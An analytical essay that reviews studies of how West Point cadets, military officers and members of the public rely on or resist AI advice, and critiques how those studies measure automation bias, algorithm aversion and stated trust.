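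Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Officers might follow AI too readily because combat rewards speed, because they know how easily they make mistakes under pressure, or because they understand little about the technology. But West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and AI, and cadets have a reason to learn when such systems fail because they can expect to use them in combat.

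| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice airplanes identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switching rate in the article's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switching rate in its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, predicted by regression | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct AI advice "rejected", easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The regression covers only rounds with wrong advice. It also controls for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and accounts for each person giving several answers.

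Kahn and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the simple comparison of 3.9% with 9.0%, but that test treats every round as independent. In the regression, the p-value is about 0.01, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice are 61% lower than the public's (95% interval 19% to 81%). The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is fairly well established.

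The cadets switched less than the public in both of the article's sets of switching rates, but it is unclear how often either group switched. The lower rates seem unlikely to count only changes towards the advice. The adviser contradicts a respondent in about half of all rounds, so the cadets would then have changed 6.5 / 50 = 13% of the answers that the adviser contradicted and 7.5 / 50 = 15% of those it confirmed. People who can do the task are unlikely to change their minds more often when someone agrees with them.

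### Did the testing label work the same way?

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how the survey described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still in training. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues note that the difference is significant among cadets and not among the public, but this alone does not show that the groups differ from each other. A direct comparison suggests that they do, since the label's effect was 3.6 percentage points larger among cadets, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 points if the rates cover all rounds with advice.

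In this case the public was a poor guide even to the effect of a treatment. The label raised switching after AI advice by 3.9 points among the cadets, nearly doubling it, but by only 0.3 points among the 702 matched respondents. A researcher who had only the matched sample might have concluded that the label hardly mattered. Matching did not help. The full nine-country sample, which includes pensioners and people who never went to university, came closer to the cadets' result, with an increase of 1.7 points.

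Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the label as a sign of "justified confidence", the goal of West Point's training. The label did not indicate accuracy in this survey, but the habit of responding to such labels may still help the cadets at work.

Both groups switched about as often with AI advice as with human advice. The cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively.

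### What does the "aversion" rate count?

Kahn and colleagues concluded from the nearly equal rates of "aversion" that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. The counts behind these rates suggest another explanation.

According to the article, the researchers looked at easier rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted the respondent's first answer. That should be about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such rounds, with or without a contradiction, is:

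Public: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

Cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524

The article's totals of 1,592 and 516 almost certainly include rounds in which the respondent and the AI agreed from the start. The regression fits this reading, since it covers 870 rounds with wrong advice, roughly half of the combined total after excluding rounds with missing answers.

Kahn and colleagues then sorted the rounds into four outcomes, according to whether the AI's advice was right and whether the respondent followed it. They defined following as switching to the AI's answer, so no outcome fits a respondent who was right, saw that the AI agreed, and kept her answer. If the totals include her, the coding treats her as having "rejected" correct advice and therefore as averse to algorithms.

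This would make the measure nearly useless for comparing groups with different levels of skill. Three invented respondents show why, assuming that the AI is right half the time:

| Respondent | First answers right | When the AI disagrees | "Automation bias" | "Algorithm aversion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless observer | 100% | Keeps her answer | 0% | 50% |
| Stubborn guesser | 50% | Keeps her answer | 0% | 50% |
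| Obedient guesser | 50% | Switches | 25% | 25% |

The faultless observer has no reason ever to switch, yet she gets the highest possible score for aversion, the same as somebody who guesses and ignores all advice. More generally, if p is the share of first answers that are right, and s is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI gives them the right one:

"Aversion" rate = ½ × [1 − (1 − p) × s]

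We can use this to estimate s, which should reveal aversion. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the public's rate of 45.1% implies that they accepted the AI's correction in 20% of the rounds in which they needed it, and the cadets' rate of 44.4% implies that they did so in 49%. On these figures, the cadets were much less averse to algorithms than the public, as the researchers had predicted.

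But the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the AI was right in 242 of the cadets' 516 rounds instead of 258, which could easily happen by chance, their 49% would fall to 23%. First answers in these rounds may also have been less accurate than during practice, because of the time limit, or more accurate, because people had learned the task. The article's appendix does not break the counts down by first answer, so the coding problem remains an inference. If the inference is correct, we can learn almost nothing from the matching rates of 44.4% and 45.1% about whether the cadets and the public were equally averse.

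Kahn and colleagues also report that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups. Any other result would be hard to get under this coding, since even the obedient guesser shows as much aversion as automation bias. The comparison used McNemar's test, which compares two counts and produces a statistic that cannot exceed their sum. The cadets' counts, 20 and 229, add up to 249, but the article gives a statistic of 339.03, so the test must have used other numbers.

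The result for wrong advice is more robust, and the published gap between the cadets and the public may be too small. Wrong advice can only mislead a respondent whose first answer was right, and the cadets, who were more skilled, probably started with the right answer more often. If first answers were again as accurate as during practice, the cadets gave in to wrong advice in 20 of the roughly 199 rounds they had started correctly (10%), and the public in 143 of roughly 414 (35%).

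The 35% figure for the public is probably too high, because it would mean that they accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice. If 65% of their first answers were right, they would have accepted both kinds of advice about 28% of the time, which is still nearly three times the cadets' rate.

### Why did the cadets make fewer errors?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is a stronger claim, but the researchers did not train anybody and surveyed cadets only once. The same article describes automation bias in the study as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the adviser was an algorithm whose output was "friendly" or "enemy". Respondents could not question it, and it gave no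 fluent explanation that might have persuaded them, so the results may not apply to officers who use a chatbot.

Greater skill at identifying airplanes, rather than training in AI, could explain why the cadets switched less often than the public. Someone who can recognize an enemy airplane from its wing tip has little reason to believe an adviser who says otherwise. The cadets correctly identified an average of 3.85 of the five practice airplanes, compared with 2.6 for the public. In the nine-country survey, each additional correct practice airplane was associated with a 1.1-point lower rate of switching after AI advice. At that rate, the cadets' 1.25 additional correct airplanes would account for only 1.4 points of the 9-point gap between the public's switching rate of 23% and the cadets' 14%.

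However, a score based on five airplanes depends heavily on luck. Only about a fifth of the variation in practice scores across the nine countries reflected lasting differences between people. If switching depends on real skill, the observed relationship understates the effect of skill about fivefold, and skill could explain some 7 of the 9 points. If switching depends on how well people think they did, as Horowitz and Kahn's hypothesis about self-confidence implies, a lucky score has the same effect as an earned one, and the smaller figure is the better estimate. The regression in the cadet study controls for practice scores, but because luck affects those scores so much, it can remove only part of any effect of skill.

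Effort may also have played a part, though the cadets earned their bonus points for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain the public's average practice score of 52%. If attentive members of the public were as good as the average cadet, more than 90% of the sample would have had to guess to produce that score.

Several other differences separate the groups:

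- **AI background.** The cadets scored higher on the index, but AI background did not predict errors in the regression, and the gap between the groups was about the same with the controls as without them. If West Point's teaching about AI protects cadets, it does so through something that the index does not capture.
- **Date.** The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person may still know little about AI. But they also accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must come from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. People who have caught a chatbot inventing a reference may be quicker to check an algorithm.
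- **Nationality.** The cadets attend an American academy, while the public sample comes from nine countries. If each country contributed equally, only about 78 of the 702 would be American. The regression does not control for country.
- **Sex.** Women switched about 3.5 points more often than men after AI advice in the nine-country survey. The public sample has 29 points more women, which would account for about one point of the gap in switching.

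Selection is harder to control for. West Point chooses its students, so they may already have been more careful than their peers when they arrived. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help separate selection from training, but all the cadets in this study were at least 21. Surveying American civilian students in the same year would control for both date and nationality. Neither comparison would require access to serving soldiers.

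Even if training explains the result, the cadets have not yet done the job. Kahn and colleagues chose them partly because the Army draws many of its senior leaders from West Point. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their survey of the public by pointing out that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. Future senior leaders and these junior personnel may differ from the public in different ways. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers.

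### Do other trained groups resist advice?

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of an AI system that the military uses to choose targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

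According to a reader's comment below the abstract, both experiments in the Israeli study compared AI with human analysts. If so, aversion there meant preferring the human, whereas in the cadet study it meant failing to switch to correct advice. The cadets followed the AI and the human about equally. The results may differ because the Israeli respondents had to consider the deaths of bystanders, while the cadets only had to name an airplane's owner. Many of the Israelis may also have had first-hand experience of war. The Israeli study had no civilian group facing the same decisions, so it cannot show whether military training contributed to the respondents' aversion.

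In one of their 2019 experiments, Logg and colleagues compared lay people with professionals who worked on national security for the American government. Both groups made forecasts and could revise them after receiving advice. Lay people gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave the advice little weight whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

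The cadets and these professionals were both less easily swayed than lay people. If the same is true of operators, a survey of the public will overstate how often operators follow a wrong algorithm and understate how often they ignore a right one. The aircraft survey can measure the benefit of resisting advice but hardly any of the harm, because its advisers were right only half the time. A cadet who is right 77% of the time loses no accuracy by ignoring such an adviser, but she would lose 18 percentage points by ignoring a system that was right 95% of the time.

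Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at why some studies of AI advice find automation bias and others do not. Nine of the studies they reviewed found it and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them work outside their usual duties. In one, medical students labelled articles by topic.

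Three more studies gave experts tasks like those they normally perform and found what the reviewers call "much weaker evidence" of automation bias. (The three groups add up to ten studies, one more than the review's total.) All four studies that found no automation bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in this literature comes from participants who have no reason to check the advice. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. But most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may itself make people rely on AI. There are too few studies to separate the effects of expertise, incentives and the type of task. Ziadeh and Knoche also don't report how large the bias was in each study, so it is hard to tell how much weaker it was in some studies than in others.

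The studies in which experts did unfamiliar work are especially relevant to the aircraft survey because they suggest that expertise offers little protection outside the expert's own task. An air-defence operator who took the survey would have no radar track, transponder reply or crew to consult. Much like everyone else in the sample, she would be matching invented wing shapes to a guide she had first seen a few minutes earlier.

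## Does stated trust in AI predict reliance on it?

Commanders who would never let researchers into an operations room might still let their officers fill in a questionnaire about AI. If people who express more trust in AI also rely more on its advice, such questionnaires could partly make up for the shortage of operators in experiments. But stated trust may not predict reliance well, since the students in Skitka's study underestimated their automated aid and still followed its wrong instructions most of the time.

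### From a general attitude to a single answer

Researchers and journalists use the word "trust" for at least four different things:

| What the researcher records | Example |
|---|---|
| Attitude to AI in general | Agreeing that "Artificial intelligence is exciting" |
| Trust in a given system | Agreeing that "The system is reliable" |
| Stated intention to use it | Agreeing that "I would follow the system's recommendation" |
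| Observed use of its advice | Changing "hostile" to "friendly" after the algorithm disagrees |

A person's general attitude toward AI, trust in a particular system, intention to rely on it, and actual reliance on it may not match. For example, a radiologist may find AI exciting but distrust the program her hospital has bought. She may intend to ignore it and still defer to it at the end of a long shift.

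In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that attitudes predict behaviour best when both concern the same action and the same target. An attitude to AI in general covers translation apps, self-driving cars and much else, so by their argument it should predict less well than a more specific attitude whether a respondent changes her answer about one airplane. Her decision also depends on how well she saw the wing tip and whether the algorithm disagreed with her.

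Chance weakens the relationship further. Suppose that trust has a correlation of 0.4 with people's underlying tendency to switch, and that two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier for the aircraft task. The correlation that a researcher can expect to observe depends on how many rounds she averages for each person:

Observed correlation = 0.4 × √[0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))], where k is the number of rounds

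That gives 0.18 for one round, 0.29 for the 4.4 rounds with AI advice that respondents saw on average, and 0.38 for 40 rounds.

A correlation of 0.18 is too weak for an employer to predict which of two applicants will defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, but it can still matter for large groups. If people switch in 23% of rounds on average, a correlation of this size means that those one standard deviation above average in trust switch in about 31%.

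### How do researchers measure trust?

The simplest way to measure stated trust is to ask one question, such as "How much do you trust this system?" This takes a few seconds, but a misreading or a passing mood can change the whole score. A scale averages several related questions, so these errors partly cancel out. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review that found 30 different scales for trust in technology and many single questions.

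The most widely used questionnaire for measuring trust is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all 12.

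McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly, where 12 questions would interrupt the work too much. People rate how much they agree that they are confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that they can trust it.

Researchers dispute whether the 12 statements measure one thing. In a preregistered experiment, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025, *To Trust or Distrust AI*) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one behaving well and the other badly. The ratings fitted two scores, for trust and distrust, better than a single score, so the researchers advise against combining the two. However, by one of their measures of fit, even the two-score version missed the standard they had set (0.103, against a limit of 0.06).

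McGrath and colleagues found the same two clusters but point out that the wording could have produced them, because all the hostile statements are in one cluster. They consider the single score usable. The three-item version has only favourable statements, so a low score could mean that someone is suspicious of the system or merely unimpressed.

### What do the scales predict?

Researchers validate a scale by checking whether its scores relate to other things as they should. McGrath and colleagues began with 270 people, who each read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version of the phone plan story, the assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception, and the customer had been stuck with it for six months. In the other, its recommendation had worked out well. Participants then filled in the trust scale and said whether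 they would use the system.

Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system had performed well. Trust scores also closely predicted intentions. Together with the system's record, demographics and people's general tendency to trust, they accounted for over 70% of the variation in intention for every application. Results were similar in a second experiment, which varied whether the system was honest and fair, and in two further experiments that included the three-item version.

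No one in these studies followed or rejected advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are a limited substitute for behaviour and recommend testing the scale against real use. Scharowski and colleagues compared trust with people's emotions, a related questionnaire and the behaviour of the AI in the video, but did not measure reliance.

The close relationship between trust and intention is also less impressive than it looks, because the questions overlap in meaning and people answer them within minutes of each other about the same invented situation. People who have just agreed they can trust an assistant will seldom say on the next page that they would ignore it. McGrath and colleagues also chose the items for the short scale partly because they correlated well with intention, although they then tested the scale on new participants.

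A general tendency to trust machines was a much weaker predictor. In the first two experiments, its correlation with trust in the particular system was between 0.13 and 0.37. In the first experiment, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.67 when the systems had performed well but close to zero when they had performed badly, so people who generally trust machines apparently trust a system no more than others do once it has performed badly.

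These results allow a rough calculation of how well a general attitude might predict behaviour. Take a correlation of 0.25 between the general attitude and trust in a system, 0.85 between trust and intention, and, as a guess, 0.5 between intention and use. If the general attitude affects use only through these steps, its correlation with use is:

0.25 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.11

Descriptions of a system can also affect stated trust and reliance very differently. In the aircraft task, the testing label's effect on switching after AI advice was 1.7 points, or about 0.04 standard deviations. Comparing this with the effect on trust scores exaggerates the difference, because a ruined phone contract is more vivid than a line about testing and a single yes-or-no answer is noisier than an average of 12 ratings. But a researcher who had seen only how strongly a system's record affects trust scores might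 have expected far more switching.

### Preferring an adviser and using its advice

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, measured both which advisers people said they preferred and how they used the advice. In two studies, people forecast geopolitical events, received advice and could then revise their forecasts. They said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they said they preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects.

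These preferences had no effect on how persuasive the advice was. Participants responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and to the adviser's confidence relative to their own. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, even though the advice would have improved their accuracy on average.

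In a later pair of experiments, reported in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants chose an adviser before receiving any advice. They tended to choose the hybrid when it was available, so the preference carried over into their choice of adviser, but how they revised their forecasts did not depend on which adviser they had chosen.

That last result provides little evidence about whether preferences affect the use of advice. When participants choose their adviser, they all get the one they prefer, so we would expect those who chose an algorithm and those who chose a human to use the advice about equally, even if preferences affect use. The studies in which participants could not choose are a better test because some people received advice from a source they liked less.

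Confusing the two kinds of measure may also have produced contradictory findings. Some experiments find that people turn from algorithmic to human forecasts once they learn how the forecasts turned out, while others find the reverse. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest this could be because the first group of experiments measured stated preferences and the second measured advice-taking. The two groups also used different forecasting tasks, which could instead explain the difference.

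### Do people who like AI miss more of its errors?

Someone may slightly prefer human forecasters and still think highly of algorithms, so a preference between two advisers is not the same as an attitude to AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes directly in *Bias in the Loop* and did find a link with reliance.

The researchers asked 3,187 Americans six questions about AI and automation, then invited them a week later to do what seemed to be an unrelated job. Only 1,230 completed it, so the researchers recruited others, for a total of 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. An AI had supposedly extracted the figure shown above each table, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them, such as the wrong year or a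 mistyped digit. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

People with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. Participants were asked about their attitudes a week before the task, so the task is unlikely to have influenced the attitudes they reported.

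Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detected errors more reliably. But the sceptics also rejected more figures that were correct, so they may simply have rejected more of everything. That would have improved their accuracy in this experiment because most of the figures were wrong. Two invented participants show how much depends on the AI's error rate:

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
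| Wrong figures rejected | 70% | 60% |
| Correct figures rejected | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy when 4 of 7 figures are wrong | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy when 1 in 20 figures is wrong | 75% | 79% |

Sceptics do better with a poor AI but worse with a good one, so an employer who read the study and hired only sceptics to check a reliable system could end up with more mistakes.

It is also uncertain whether the participants' attitudes to AI caused the difference. Every figure supposedly came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the enthusiasts would have been equally uncritical of a human colleague's figures. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will appear to like AI if most statements on an attitude scale are favourable, and they will also click "correct" more often. Randomly attributing half of the figures to a human would separate the two explanations. Beck and colleagues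 call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics, but the strongest of several predictors can still be weak.

### Why do the airplane results point both ways?

In Horowitz and Kahn's plotted averages, switching rises with trust, but in their regressions the coefficient for sentiment towards AI is negative. These results still have to be reconciled.

To interpret the sign, we need to know whether high scores mean a favourable or a hostile view of AI. They probably mean a favourable view, because respondents leaned that way and the average score is 16, above the midpoint of 14. Applying this to the sign assumes that the regressions use the same score.

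The average could also be 16 if the researchers added up the answers without reverse-scoring the hostile statements. A high score would then partly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, and we could learn little about trust from the negative coefficient. Checking their data and code would settle this.

If the score does run from hostile to favourable, the averages and the regressions can both be right. People with more AI background tend to trust AI more, and over most of the range they also switch more. Suppose that switching rises by 2.5 percentage points with each standard deviation of background but falls by 0.5 points with each standard deviation of trust among people with the same background. If trust and background have a correlation of 0.4, the plain averages will show switching rising with trust:

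−0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = +0.5 points

A researcher who knows only how much people trust AI should use the unadjusted averages to predict their switching. The regression coefficient indicates whether trust adds anything to the prediction once she also knows their background, politics and other characteristics.

Kahn and colleagues' regression on cadets and members of the public found no detectable relationship between attitudes to AI and following wrong advice. It covers 870 rounds, and respondents followed the wrong advice in roughly 16% of them. With so few errors, the regression had about a one-in-five chance of missing an effect in which a one-standard-deviation difference in attitude raised this rate to 20%, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. Beck and colleagues could detect weaker relationships because they had seven judgments from each of the 1,230 people whose attitudes they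 knew.

### What do officers say they would trust?

Some surveys of military personnel measure only stated trust, often with a conjoint experiment. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe a product or policy, vary each of its listed features at random, and ask for a rating or a choice. Because they assign the features independently, they can estimate how much each one affects the responses.

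For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) gave such a survey in October 2023 to officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include the military's future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army uses a new AI-enabled technology, and rated each from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated the technology. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, apparently about the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 ratings. He calls the group a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

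Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Technologies with the highest precision averaged 0.70, those with substantial precision 0.62 and those with moderate precision 0.59. The difference between the highest and the lowest is the average marginal component effect of precision, meaning the change in the average rating when one feature changes and all the others vary as before:

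0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11, or 0.44 of a step on the five-point scale

Officers also gave higher ratings to technologies that kept some human control, and to those that collected intelligence rather than carried out strikes (by 0.07). Fewer civilian deaths, more soldiers saved, a greater contribution to the mission and international regulation all raised trust. Whether adversaries also used the technology made no clear difference.

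Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but the officers made no such decision. He also describes the effects as changes in the probability of trust, but the outcome is a rating, so an effect of 0.11 does not mean that 11% more officers would use the technology. All of them may have given slightly higher ratings, or a few may have given much higher ones.

The survey is good evidence about which features make such officers more comfortable with a technology. When Lushenko showed them the same description twice, their answers agreed 87% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. One officer wanted precision "above 95% accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, which is useful for anyone deciding what to buy. But the descriptions included how many people the technology had killed and saved, and an officer on duty has to accept or reject a recommendation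 before she knows either number.

Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially if these contributed most to the mission. But West Point cadets in the aircraft task followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, so the survey answers don't necessarily mean that future officers are easily misled by AI. The two groups of cadets differ, as do the groups they were compared with, but the results don't conflict, since a person can tolerate an imperfect system and still check what it recommends.

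### Support without trust

People may also support a technology they don't trust. Kreps, Lushenko and colleagues called this the "trust paradox" in 2023. In their conjoint experiment on armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation, Americans' support for using AI exceeded their trust in it, most clearly for police surveillance. In a second experiment, the researchers traced this support to several beliefs, including that the benefits outweigh the risks, that later versions will be more trustworthy, and that people who don't use AI will miss out.

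People can reasonably use something they distrust when the alternative is worse. A patient may agree to a risky operation because her illness is riskier. The finding is still useful because it shows that a low trust score does not imply opposition.

Trust can still predict support for police use of AI when average support is higher than average trust. Suppose three people rate their trust at 2, 3 and 4 and their support at 3, 4 and 5. Each person's support is one point higher than their trust, yet the two ratings are perfectly correlated. Comparing the averages also assumes that a 3 for trust means the same as a 3 for support, which is hard to establish. And supporting police use of AI is different from relying on it, since the police, not the respondent, will have to judge its output.

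### Where attitudes matter anyway

Attitudes toward AI can still matter when they only weakly predict how people use its advice, because somebody has to adopt a system before anyone can rely on it. The forecasting experiments suggest that preferences affect which adviser people choose even when they don't affect what people do with the advice. Lushenko argues that senior officers have considerable freedom in how they develop new technology, train people to use it and introduce it into their units. If they distrust a system, they may delay it or require so many approvals that it arrives too late to help. Junior operators often don't have this freedom, so their attitudes probably matter less for adoption.

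For public policy, a general attitude can be the right thing to measure. Voters decide whether to support a ban on autonomous weapons, not whether to accept a particular target identification, so a survey question about the ban matches the decision it is meant to predict. Similarly, the officers' preference for international regulation is evidence about the rules they would welcome, regardless of how they might act when using the system.

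People's consent to the use of AI matters whether or not their stated trust predicts reliance. A patient may object to an algorithm reading her scan, or a defendant to a risk score influencing his sentence, though neither will use the advice. Evidence that doctors or judges rely on it appropriately would not by itself answer these objections.

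## Does a hypothetical task show what people do when it counts?

In the aircraft task, nobody has to live with the respondent's decision the way a patient or a defendant has to live with one made with the help of AI. Respondents also lack the instruments, colleagues and long experience that someone making the same choice at work would have. Any of these differences could change how much they rely on the algorithm, but there is little direct evidence of how most of them would.

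### Consequences and blame

People may be more cautious about handing a decision to an algorithm when a mistake can kill, but that is different from checking the decision carefully. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were most averse to AI when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. But *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer mental shortcuts to careful analysis even in medical diagnosis.

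Blame can push reliance in either direction, depending on which mistake an organisation punishes more. Let q be the probability, in an operator's view, that the advice is right. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice and O the blame for overriding right advice. By following, she risks (1 − q) × F, and by overriding, q × O. If she wants to avoid blame, she should follow the advice when:

q > F / (F + O)

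Suppose a decision-maker is trying to minimise blame from her superiors. If they blame her equally for following wrong advice and overriding correct advice, she follows advice she thinks is more likely right than wrong. If they blame her three times as much for overriding correct advice, she follows it when she thinks it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If they blame her three times as much for following wrong advice, that threshold rises to 75%. A survey respondent faces neither kind of blame, so her answers cannot show whether an organisation's rules would make her more or less likely to follow the advice.

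The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which Mosier and colleagues varied pilots' accountability and found no significant effect. But the pilots were in a simulator, and those held accountable faced at most an uncomfortable conversation with a researcher.

### Pay for accuracy

Researchers can give participants a small stake by paying them for correct answers. Horowitz and Kahn mention no such payment, so a respondent who studied each airplane apparently earned no more than one who guessed. A bonus should lead people to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, if they have some way to tell the two apart.

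Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which online crowd workers made decisions with AI. The review covers work up to November 2023. Only 52 papers mentioned a bonus, and some of those bonuses depended on finishing the task or on luck. Eight papers contained no information about pay. Researchers usually set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results.

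The few experiments that varied pay had different results. In one, rewards affected overreliance, while in another, the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model, at least within the narrow range tested. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differed and a bonus could change how people use advice without changing how much they say they trust it.

Many bonuses may also be too small to matter. One study in the review paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, so being right was worth 7 cents more than being wrong. Suppose checking the AI's advice takes 20 seconds and raises a worker's chance of being right by 15 percentage points. Each check then earns her an average of 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 cents, or $1.89 for an hour of checking. She would do better to accept the advice and look for another job on the platform. If such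 a bonus made no difference to reliance, that wouldn't show that stakes don't matter.

### Other information, procedures and fatigue

An operator can often consult something besides the algorithm and her own eyes. Suppose that she thinks an airplane is friendly, at odds of 3 to 1, and an algorithm that is right 80% of the time identifies it as hostile. Its record makes that evidence of 4 to 1 in the other direction:

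3/1 × 1/4 = 3/4

The odds now slightly favour "hostile", so she should follow the algorithm. But suppose she also receives a transponder reply, which she would never have received in the survey. If such a reply is ten times as likely to come from a friendly airplane as from a hostile one, the odds become 30 to 4 in favour of "friendly", and she should reject the same advice.

More information should therefore reduce reliance on wrong advice, if people use that information. But the students in Skitka's study had instruments they knew to be infallible and still followed the aid's wrong instructions most of the time, so the reduction may be much smaller than this calculation suggests.

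The procedure determines whether doing nothing counts as resisting an algorithm or relying on it. In the aircraft survey, a respondent who doesn't bother to reconsider will probably repeat her first answer, and so appear to resist the algorithm. With some weapons, doing nothing lets the system act. In Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, describes friendly-fire incidents in which an on-screen message warned operators that the system would fire unless they intervened. They did nothing in the short time they had, and it fired. The same passivity that lowers the switching rate in a survey would raise reliance on such a system.

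Fatigue probably makes passivity more common, but neither aircraft study measured fatigue. The West Point cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, whereas an operator may watch a screen for hours. The influence of colleagues is harder to predict. A second person may notice a mistake, but may also reassure an operator who was right to have doubts.

### What happens when errors are rare?

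The aircraft survey differs most from work with a good system in how often the advice is wrong. Eight of the nine conditions include advice, and half of that advice is wrong, so a respondent can expect 10 × 4/9 = 4.4 wrong recommendations in ten rounds. Compare her with an operator who handles 100 cases a week using a system that errs once in 200 cases:

| | Survey respondent, ten rounds | Operator, one week |
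|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 8.9 | 100 |
| Share that are wrong | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected wrong recommendations | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of meeting none | 0.3% | 61% |

The operator would need almost nine weeks to meet as many errors as the respondent meets in a few minutes.

Researchers have a good reason to make errors frequent, since rare errors would leave them few responses to wrong advice to study. In the nine-country survey, 9,016 people received advice in a total of 80,158 rounds, and the advice was wrong in about 40,000 of them. At the operator's error rate, it would have been wrong in only about 400.

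The drawback is that the survey cannot show complacency, which means checking a system too little because it has nearly always been right. To become complacent, a person needs a long run of good advice and some way of knowing that it was good. In the aircraft survey, the chance that even the first five recommendations are all correct is 1 in 32. A respondent who received such a run wouldn't know it, since feedback apparently ended with the practice rounds.

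Checking also finds fewer errors for the same effort when errors are rare. If each check takes 30 seconds, a survey participant who checks all the advice spends about a minute for every error she could find, while the operator spends 100 minutes (200 × 30 seconds). The operator may reasonably check less often when an error would only waste someone's afternoon. If an error could bring down an airliner, the 100 minutes are worth spending, and skipping the checks would be complacent.

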